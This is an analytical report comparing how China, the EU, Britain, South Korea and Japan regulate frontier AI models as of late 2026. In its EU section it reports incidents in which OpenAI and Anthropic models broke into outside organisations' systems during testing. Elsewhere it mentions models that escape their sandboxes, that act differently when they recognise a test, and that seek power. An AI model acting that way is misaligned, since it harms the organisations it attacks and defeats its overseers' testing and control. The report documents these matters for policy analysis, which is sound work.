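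For the most capable models, Chinese regulation relies more on trust. In an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said that the regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Instead, it depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to Zhang.

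### Models and services outside the rules

Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China, which excludes research and internal applications, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) noted. A developer can therefore train a model and let its own engineers use it without filing. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to assess the risk from using a frontier model internally.

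Sales to businesses are harder to classify because the measures do not define "the public". Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two views among practitioners. One is that a service for a few named companies that use it only internally is not public. The other is that a standard product sold to any company that wants it is public, especially if the buyers build it into products for their own customers.

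The measures also largely exclude services that Chinese companies offer only abroad. DeepSeek needs a filing for its chatbot in China, but Article 2 covers providing services and does not mention publishing weights. If a developer posts a model for download and someone in Brazil uses it to run a service, that service needs no Chinese filing. A draft export catalogue could restrict some releases, but it is separate from the filing system.

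The rules cover foreign models that serve the Chinese public from abroad. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules. Jincheng Tongda & Neal consider it impractical for a multinational to offer its overseas model directly to the Chinese public, and say the usual solution is to connect to a filed Chinese model.

### Labels and human-like services

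Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-generated content. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the technical details for explicit labels, which people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture, and implicit labels, which software can read in the file's metadata. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the labels have to stay with the content when a user downloads, copies or exports it, so a foreign company may need to change its global product for China.

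Labels help people recognise a fake video or a machine-written news story, but they don't protect against a model that writes working attack code, since an attacker has no reason to keep the label.

In July 2026, separate rules took effect for human-like services, such as companion chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. It also proposed a security assessment for services with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. SB 53 does not cover the kind of harm these measures address.

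### Frontier risks in guidance and draft standards

Chinese authorities have written about losing control of AI since at least 2024, mostly in documents that do not bind developers. In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. It said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added that a sudden, unexpected leap in a model's intelligence might come first.

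*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on content. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 recognises loss of control and the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and calls for shared guidelines on catastrophic risks.

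TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, has a more urgent tone. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that the pace and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee and control. It also describes cyberattacks that AI has made more automated and larger in scale.

The new version gives much more space to agents, with an appendix that covers them from design to retirement. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares its advice to managing staff: an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and withdraw the agent's credentials when retiring it. The framework also sorts risks into five levels and proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision.

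TC260's idea of safety is broader than the one in SB 53. OhmyNews notes that TC260's framework lists threats to ideological security and the loss of cultural diversity, and treats other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies. The framework is not mandatory, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, so a developer that ignored its advice on loss of control would not break a rule.

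Binding rules may come first for agents. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and says that users should keep the final decision. China has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety research group Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first.

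### State-linked safety benchmarks

Some testing goes beyond the filing standard. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them, issues certificates and publishes results. Its 2026 round, with tests planned for June and July, also covered AI smartphones and the platforms on which companies develop models.

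In July 2025, CAICT published safety assessments of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes these as tests of models that write code, so the ratings do not cover every kind of danger.

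Other CAICT results suggest that a model can become more capable without becoming safer. The institute reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1. R1 shows its reasoning to users, so such content can matter even if the final answer is harmless.

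ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so customers often cannot use them to avoid high-risk models. Companies also choose whether to register, and a poor rating does not by itself stop a release.

A second benchmark is being prepared. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts for it in July, arguing that existing frameworks could not meet the needs of safety governance. The benchmark will include stress tests and jailbreaks, which would make it harder to pass than a list of direct questions. But it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, and its six dimensions include content safety and "value alignment". It may well test the same kinds of content more thoroughly without adding biological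 weapons or loss of control.

### What the regulator has done

After a service launches, the authorities can inspect it and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the model. The authorities can punish violations of the measures under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

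Local offices began using these powers early. In 2024, the cyberspace office of a district in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had produced prohibited content and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days. Another office in the city ordered a company to stop offering access to ChatGPT without a security assessment.

A national campaign against the misuse of AI followed in 2025. That June, the CAC reported that in the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and agents, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content, and acted against about 3,700 accounts. These figures show that the regulator acts often, but not how severely, because they do not separate permanent removals from temporary restrictions or include a total for fines.

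China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) says that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Both the Chongqing cases and the national campaign concerned prohibited content, missing procedures or the misuse of AI products. Neither targeted a leading developer for releasing a model with dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and the filing rules give the regulator no test on which to base such a case.

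### The plans of November 2026

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced safety standards covering AI models from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that the agency is also speeding up legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more closely and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

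Standards that apply from the start of development could close the largest gap in the present system, which doesn't require review of a model until somebody offers it to the public. A duty to disclose incidents could go further than SB 53, which keeps incident reports out of California's public records. How far it goes would depend largely on what counts as an incident and whether developers would report to the public or only to the state.

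Wang also promised companies transition periods, guidance and room to experiment. The government will keep encouraging open AI development under its plan through 2030, so it seems unlikely to require a licence for every release of model weights.

China has been moving towards a general AI law for some time. In May, a vice minister of justice called comprehensive AI legislation a priority for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, includes some AI provisions. Wang's announcement adds detail about what further rules may cover, but developers have no new duties until the standards or a law takes effect.

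### Whether China is stricter than the United States

China has stricter rules for launching a chatbot. A company must submit an assessment before release and label what the model produces, and a regulator can suspend the service without suing first. Under SB 53, no official has comparable control over a release, and the law does not cover most small companies.

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow a plan for handling the dangers it covers, while China's filing standard does not require a test for any of those dangers. A company could file a model that answers questions about Chinese history correctly without testing whether it can break into a power company's network.

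Senior officials' priorities fit this pattern, though not perfectly. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that he listed political security first, with deepfakes and rumours as examples, and cyberattacks second. Loss of control is not among the six, but President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and a senior CAC official warned on 1 September about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack outside systems.

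China may control dangerous capabilities by less visible means. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system of developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Officials can also pressure a company in private, though outsiders would find this hard to verify. Wang Zhiwei's remarks about missing tests suggest that the formal system is still incomplete.

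The evidence suggests that China is stricter about content and public services, but not about dangerous capabilities. China could change this more easily than the United States could. The CAC already reviews services before launch, so it could add tests for cyber or biological risks by revising a standard, whereas Congress or a state legislature would first have to create the power to hold a model back. The new tests would still miss internal models and weights published for use abroad unless the government also widened the scope of the rules.

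### Content rules and frontier risks on the enforcement scale

China had reached stage four for content rules by the end of 2024. The Interim Measures were in force, the regulator had the power to apply them, and local offices had issued warnings and suspended services. China was still at stage four at the end of 2025, after the campaign against thousands of AI products and the start of mandatory labelling, and it remains there in December 2026, with more rules to enforce.

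China had not reached stage one for frontier risks at the end of 2024, when its main document on loss of control was a voluntary framework, or at the end of 2025, after the framework's second version. It still has not reached it in December 2026, because Framework 3.0 is not mandatory and no binding rule requires developers to test for catastrophic capabilities. The mandatory standard for agents, still a draft, could change this for one type of system.

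## European Union: duties set by training compute

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the dangers that China's filing standard leaves out, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Like California's SB 53, it identifies those models mainly by training compute, but its threshold is one-tenth as high and it sets no minimum revenue. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

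### How a model comes under the Act

The duties fall on a model's provider, normally its developer, when the provider places the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes giving the model away or building it into the provider's own product. A provider that offers Europeans only a chatbot therefore has duties for the model behind it.

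European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely through the EU's economy or society.

| Training compute (operations) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
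|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | Normally no duties as a general-purpose model | No duties |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ | Baseline duties | No duties |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Baseline and systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| Above 10²⁶ | Baseline and systemic-risk duties | Some duties for every developer, most only above $500 million in revenue |

A developer with better methods can train a stronger model with fewer operations, and the Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must also adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it.

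Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The deadline can therefore pass before training ends. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, notes that under the Act providers are expected to know in advance, because they have to reserve computing power for a large training run. A provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

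If a provider doesn't notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate it, but first has to find out about the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter on this weakness from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their compute and test results.

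### Baseline duties and the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must keep technical documentation on training, testing and results ready for the AI Office, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

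| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with an open-source release | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
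| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A licence that forbids commercial use, like the one for Cohere's Command, would probably not qualify.

The exemption makes sense for ordinary models because an open release already gives other companies much of what the documentation would contain. The release does not disclose the training data, which is why the two copyright-related duties remain.

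Openness is a much weaker reason to exempt a model with systemic risk, because the developer cannot take back published weights. Under the Act, open models above the threshold therefore lose their exemption and must meet all the baseline duties as well as the systemic-risk duties.

A company that adapts someone else's model can also become a provider. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's threshold, this happens when the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the adaptation would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴, far more than most fine-tuning takes.

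### What systemic risk adds

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 55, which gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and document the results.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
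- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

SB 53 lets a company choose its own safeguards and then requires it to follow them. Article 55 goes further, because a provider that carefully followed a weak plan could still break the law by failing to reduce a risk. But the AI Act does not define how much reduction is enough. It also requires no license, so a provider may release a model before any official has looked at its evaluations.

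### The representative of a foreign provider

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Article 54, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, requires a written mandate. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the release, and answer the AI Office's reasoned requests. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the provider.

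The representative must also end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why. This could give the regulator some information about a company outside the EU, but only a limited amount, because the provider chooses the representative and can decide how much to show it. Article 54 does not make the representative pay the provider's fines.

### The Code of Practice

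Article 55 is too general for an engineer to work out which tests to run, so independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a voluntary Code of Practice between October 2024 and July 2025. Providers can rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security concerns only 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

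Under the safety chapter, a company should write a safety framework and apply it to each model with systemic risk. It should always assess four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It should also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, add safeguards, protect the model's weights, and send the AI Office a report on the model. If the remaining risk is above the accepted level, the company should not go ahead with the model.

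This last commitment has no equivalent in SB 53, although the company still sets the level. The chapter also sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, compared with 15 days for most critical incidents in California.

The European Commission's list of signatories shows three positions:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Cohere have signed the whole Code, as has Mistral, the leading French developer.
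- xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.
- Meta and the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do not appear on the list.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta openly declined to sign the Code. He expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties as Mistral, but they must propose another adequate way to meet them, which the Commission then assesses. A missing signature therefore does not prove that a Chinese developer breaks the law, but it leaves outside observers without a common set of commitments against which to compare its conduct.

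### The AI Office's powers

In spring 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to use these powers over general-purpose models, listed from mildest to most severe:

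1. **Information request.** Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information that show whether a provider meets its duties. The request must give a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation.** If the information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model itself.
3. **Restriction.** Under Article 93, it can tell a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
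4. **Fine.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, or 3% of its turnover. The maximum fine is never below €15 million, so smaller developers could lose a larger share of their turnover. For a company with €100 million in turnover, that share is 15%. For a large company, losing the European market might cost much more than the fine.

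The AI Office supervises many AI products as well as models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, gives it sole responsibility for most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. For example, it would oversee OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority would normally oversee a retailer's assistant built on the same model. For the products it supervises, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it complies.

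The AI Office may be limited more by its staffing than by its legal powers. The Commission added 38 people to the office before enforcement began and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office. In September, the Commission said it was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)), so it may not yet be able to fully use its power to evaluate them.

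### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign model providers in the EU. Mondaq's legal analysis, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, but the earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on the requests on 26 August.

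The European Commission sent AI companies two sets of questions. One covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the first set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

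Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could make them sound optional. For AI products, a company need not answer a simple request, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. The analysis on Mondaq describes requests to model providers as formal and legally binding.

The Commission then asked about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission before they informed the public. The AI Office found the documents they voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk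 adds that it wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine under the model rules had become public by then.

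### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, so the companies can argue that the exemption covers them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already dispute this question and that the cases against the two companies could depend on it.

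The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument looks stronger if a company had already released the model involved in Europe, because the exemption covers work before release. A decision in the companies' favour would leave a gap for internal use, similar to the one in China's filing rules.

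### Later deadlines and the July 2026 delay

Providers have had to meet the duties for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. For models on the EU market before that date, such as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027. The extra time spares developers from reconstructing old records at short notice, but some widely used models will remain less well documented until the deadline.

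The Digital Omnibus changed another part of the Act by postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are products used for sensitive purposes such as choosing job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These are 16 and 12 months later than the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

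EU legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that many national authorities and testing procedures were not ready. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The delay is still a loss for people whom such systems assess in the meantime. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers over them, so it is not evidence that Europe has suspended its frontier safety rules.

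### Whether the Act can bind developers anywhere

The Act applies in the same way to any provider that places a model on the EU market, whether it is based in Hangzhou, in San Francisco or, like Mistral, in Paris. Supporters can point out that the largest American developers have European customers and staff, so they have revenue and offices to lose. The representative gives the Commission someone to contact, and the August requests show that the Commission is willing to question Chinese companies too. A developer that wants European business customers also has a commercial reason to provide the documents those customers need.

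The argument is much weaker for a company with no assets or staff in the EU. Suppose such a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, posts the weights on a foreign website and never appoints a representative. It would owe every systemic-risk duty if the release counted as placing the model on the EU market. The Commission could send questions and impose a fine, but it might get no answer and have nothing to seize. It could try to stop European companies from offering the model, though private copies would remain in use.

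The Act is therefore hardest to enforce against open-weight developers without a European business, whose releases are also the hardest to undo. Political pressure might weaken enforcement even where the Commission's legal power is clear. The US administration criticised the Code of Practice, and Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If this pressure kept the Commission from acting against those companies, their European offices would do little to make the Act easier to enforce.

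### Progress through the enforcement stages

The EU had not reached stage one for general-purpose models at the end of 2024. The Act had entered into force on 1 August 2024, but KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* shows that its chapters were to apply in steps, with the chapter on these models applying from August 2025. By the end of 2025 the EU was at stage one, because the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

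In December 2026 the EU is at stage two. The Commission has used its powers to demand information from named companies but has not yet opened formal proceedings. It will reach stage three if it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bloomberg expects, and stage four only if it then issues an order or a fine.

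## Britain, South Korea and Japan: three other approaches

Britain, South Korea and Japan have each chosen a lighter system than the European Union's. Britain has a government laboratory that tests frontier models but no law governing them. South Korea has a broad AI law, but its fines are small and the government has suspended them for at least a year. Japan's law has no fines and relies on official advice and the threat of publishing a company's name.

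### How Britain's testing institute gets access to models

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

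Under voluntary agreements, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers let AISI test their models before release, as Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. AISI can warn a developer about what it finds, but the developer decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway.

In April 2024, the AI Security Institute tested publicly available models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. It has since studied whether chatbots can change people's political opinions and whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If a model behaved well only when tested, the institute's other results would be misleading.

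AISI's researchers don't receive information about how developers train the leading models. The institute also shares much of its research only with selected recipients, so the public often can't tell what it found or whether a company acted on the findings.

### What happens when AISI is refused access

In 2024, a House of Commons committee raised concerns about reports that AISI, which relies on voluntary access, had been unable to get some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. A clearer case came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos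 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting frontier models. AISI resumed testing in October, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after Britain worked with developers and the US government. A foreign government may therefore be able to cut off AISI's access even when a developer wants to cooperate.

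Parliament has never given AISI the power to block a release. Other British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release that poses an unacceptable risk, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

### Calls for a British AI law

In March 2025, a minister said the British government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate for the most powerful AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). By October, the government's emphasis had changed. Asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding powers, Baroness Lloyd said for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, under laws such as those on data protection and equality (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

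Parliament's human rights committee rejected that approach on 14 September 2026. It argued that rules at the point of use put responsibility on organisations that use AI rather than those that design it. A council that buys a biased system, for example, may have to answer for a fault that only the developer could have found. The committee called for an AI bill that would ban some uses, require prior approval for other high-risk systems and create a single regulator with power to impose sanctions.

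The government had two months to respond to the committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government made no commitments by the deadline. The group campaigns for stronger privacy protection and had given evidence to the committee.

Ministers have been more open to a narrower measure, and on 12 October they proposed to consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that a reporting duty might apply only to victims of an incident, such as hospitals and utilities, and not to AI companies (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises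 greater safeguards*). A hospital can report that an AI agent broke into its network, but it may not know which model the agent used or why the developer's safeguards failed.

Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to the same bill that concern statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends instead that ministers decide which risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the rules. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

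If AISI had the powers itself, companies might tell it less, because the same staff who help them test a model could also punish them for the results. The committee's model avoids that risk, but a separate regulator would need its own experts, or it would depend on AISI for every technical judgement.

At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham focused on an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his aims, which include human control over AI, prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but did not announce that he would require them to accept it.

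### Whom South Korea's AI Basic Act covers

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The Act imposes separate duties for sensitive uses of AI and for very large systems, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both.

High-impact systems are those that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care and hiring. Their operators need a risk management plan, human oversight, user protections, records and a way to explain results, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters.

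South Korea's duties for very large systems start at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, as in California's SB 53. The criteria also include whether the system uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below South Korea's.

Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which describes the ministry's drafts, they must also manage incidents and submit the results of their safety measures. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish such information.

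The Act also covers activities abroad that affect Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions, which Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* takes from the draft decree:

- It has total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million).
- It earns at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) a year from AI services.
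- It has an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day over three months.

The representative answers the government's inquiries and is responsible for safety reports. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies as likely to need one. A foreign start-up that only posts weights for download could fall below all three thresholds, even if many Koreans run its model.

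### Fines that South Korea has suspended

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $21,000. SB 53 allows almost 50 times as much for a single violation. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative, and ignoring a corrective order.

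Skipping a risk assessment is not on that list, so the ministry would first have to order the developer of a very large model to correct the violation, and could fine it only if it ignored the order. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost a company far more than the fine if the company obeyed.

For now, the ministry is not using most of these tools. Yoo (2026) reported the day before the Act took effect that companies would have at least a year's grace from both fact-finding investigations and fines, which means until late January 2027 at the earliest. The duties still apply. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had rejected requests to suspend them too.

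A grace period is reasonable for a small company that has never had to document an AI system, especially since the government settled the detailed rules only shortly before the Act took effect. It is harder to justify for OpenAI or Google, which already write such documents for other governments. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry as seeking an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Companies that have complied may now be at a disadvantage to those that waited.

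### How Japan's advice and public naming work

Japan's AI law, Act No. 53 of 4 June 2025, mainly promotes the technology. Its first article calls AI a foundation for the country's economic and social development (Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025)). The prime minister leads an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, supported by a council of about forty officials and a team of academic experts, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. The government approved its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025.

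Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures. If a company does not, the government can give it guidance and advice under Article 16, and can publish information about the case, including the company's name if it considers this necessary. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* confirms that the Act prescribes no penalties.

Japan's system depends on companies caring about their reputation there. A bank that learns its chatbot supplier has ignored official advice may cancel the contract, which could cost the supplier more than South Korea's maximum fine. The government can also change its advice quickly when the technology changes, and it can give advice without first proving a violation in court.

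Publicity works poorly against a company with no Japanese customers to lose. It could help a tool designed to make sexual deepfakes, since potential users would learn from an official warning where to find it. The Act also doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, so the government would often have to learn about a problem from someone else before it could give advice.

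It is unclear whether the government has ever named a company under the Act. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, says the naming power was first used in January 2026, in an action over deepfakes, but this is weak evidence without an official notice that identifies the company and cites the Act. Even if the account is correct, the case concerned harmful images, not the risks that the EU and California regulate in frontier models.

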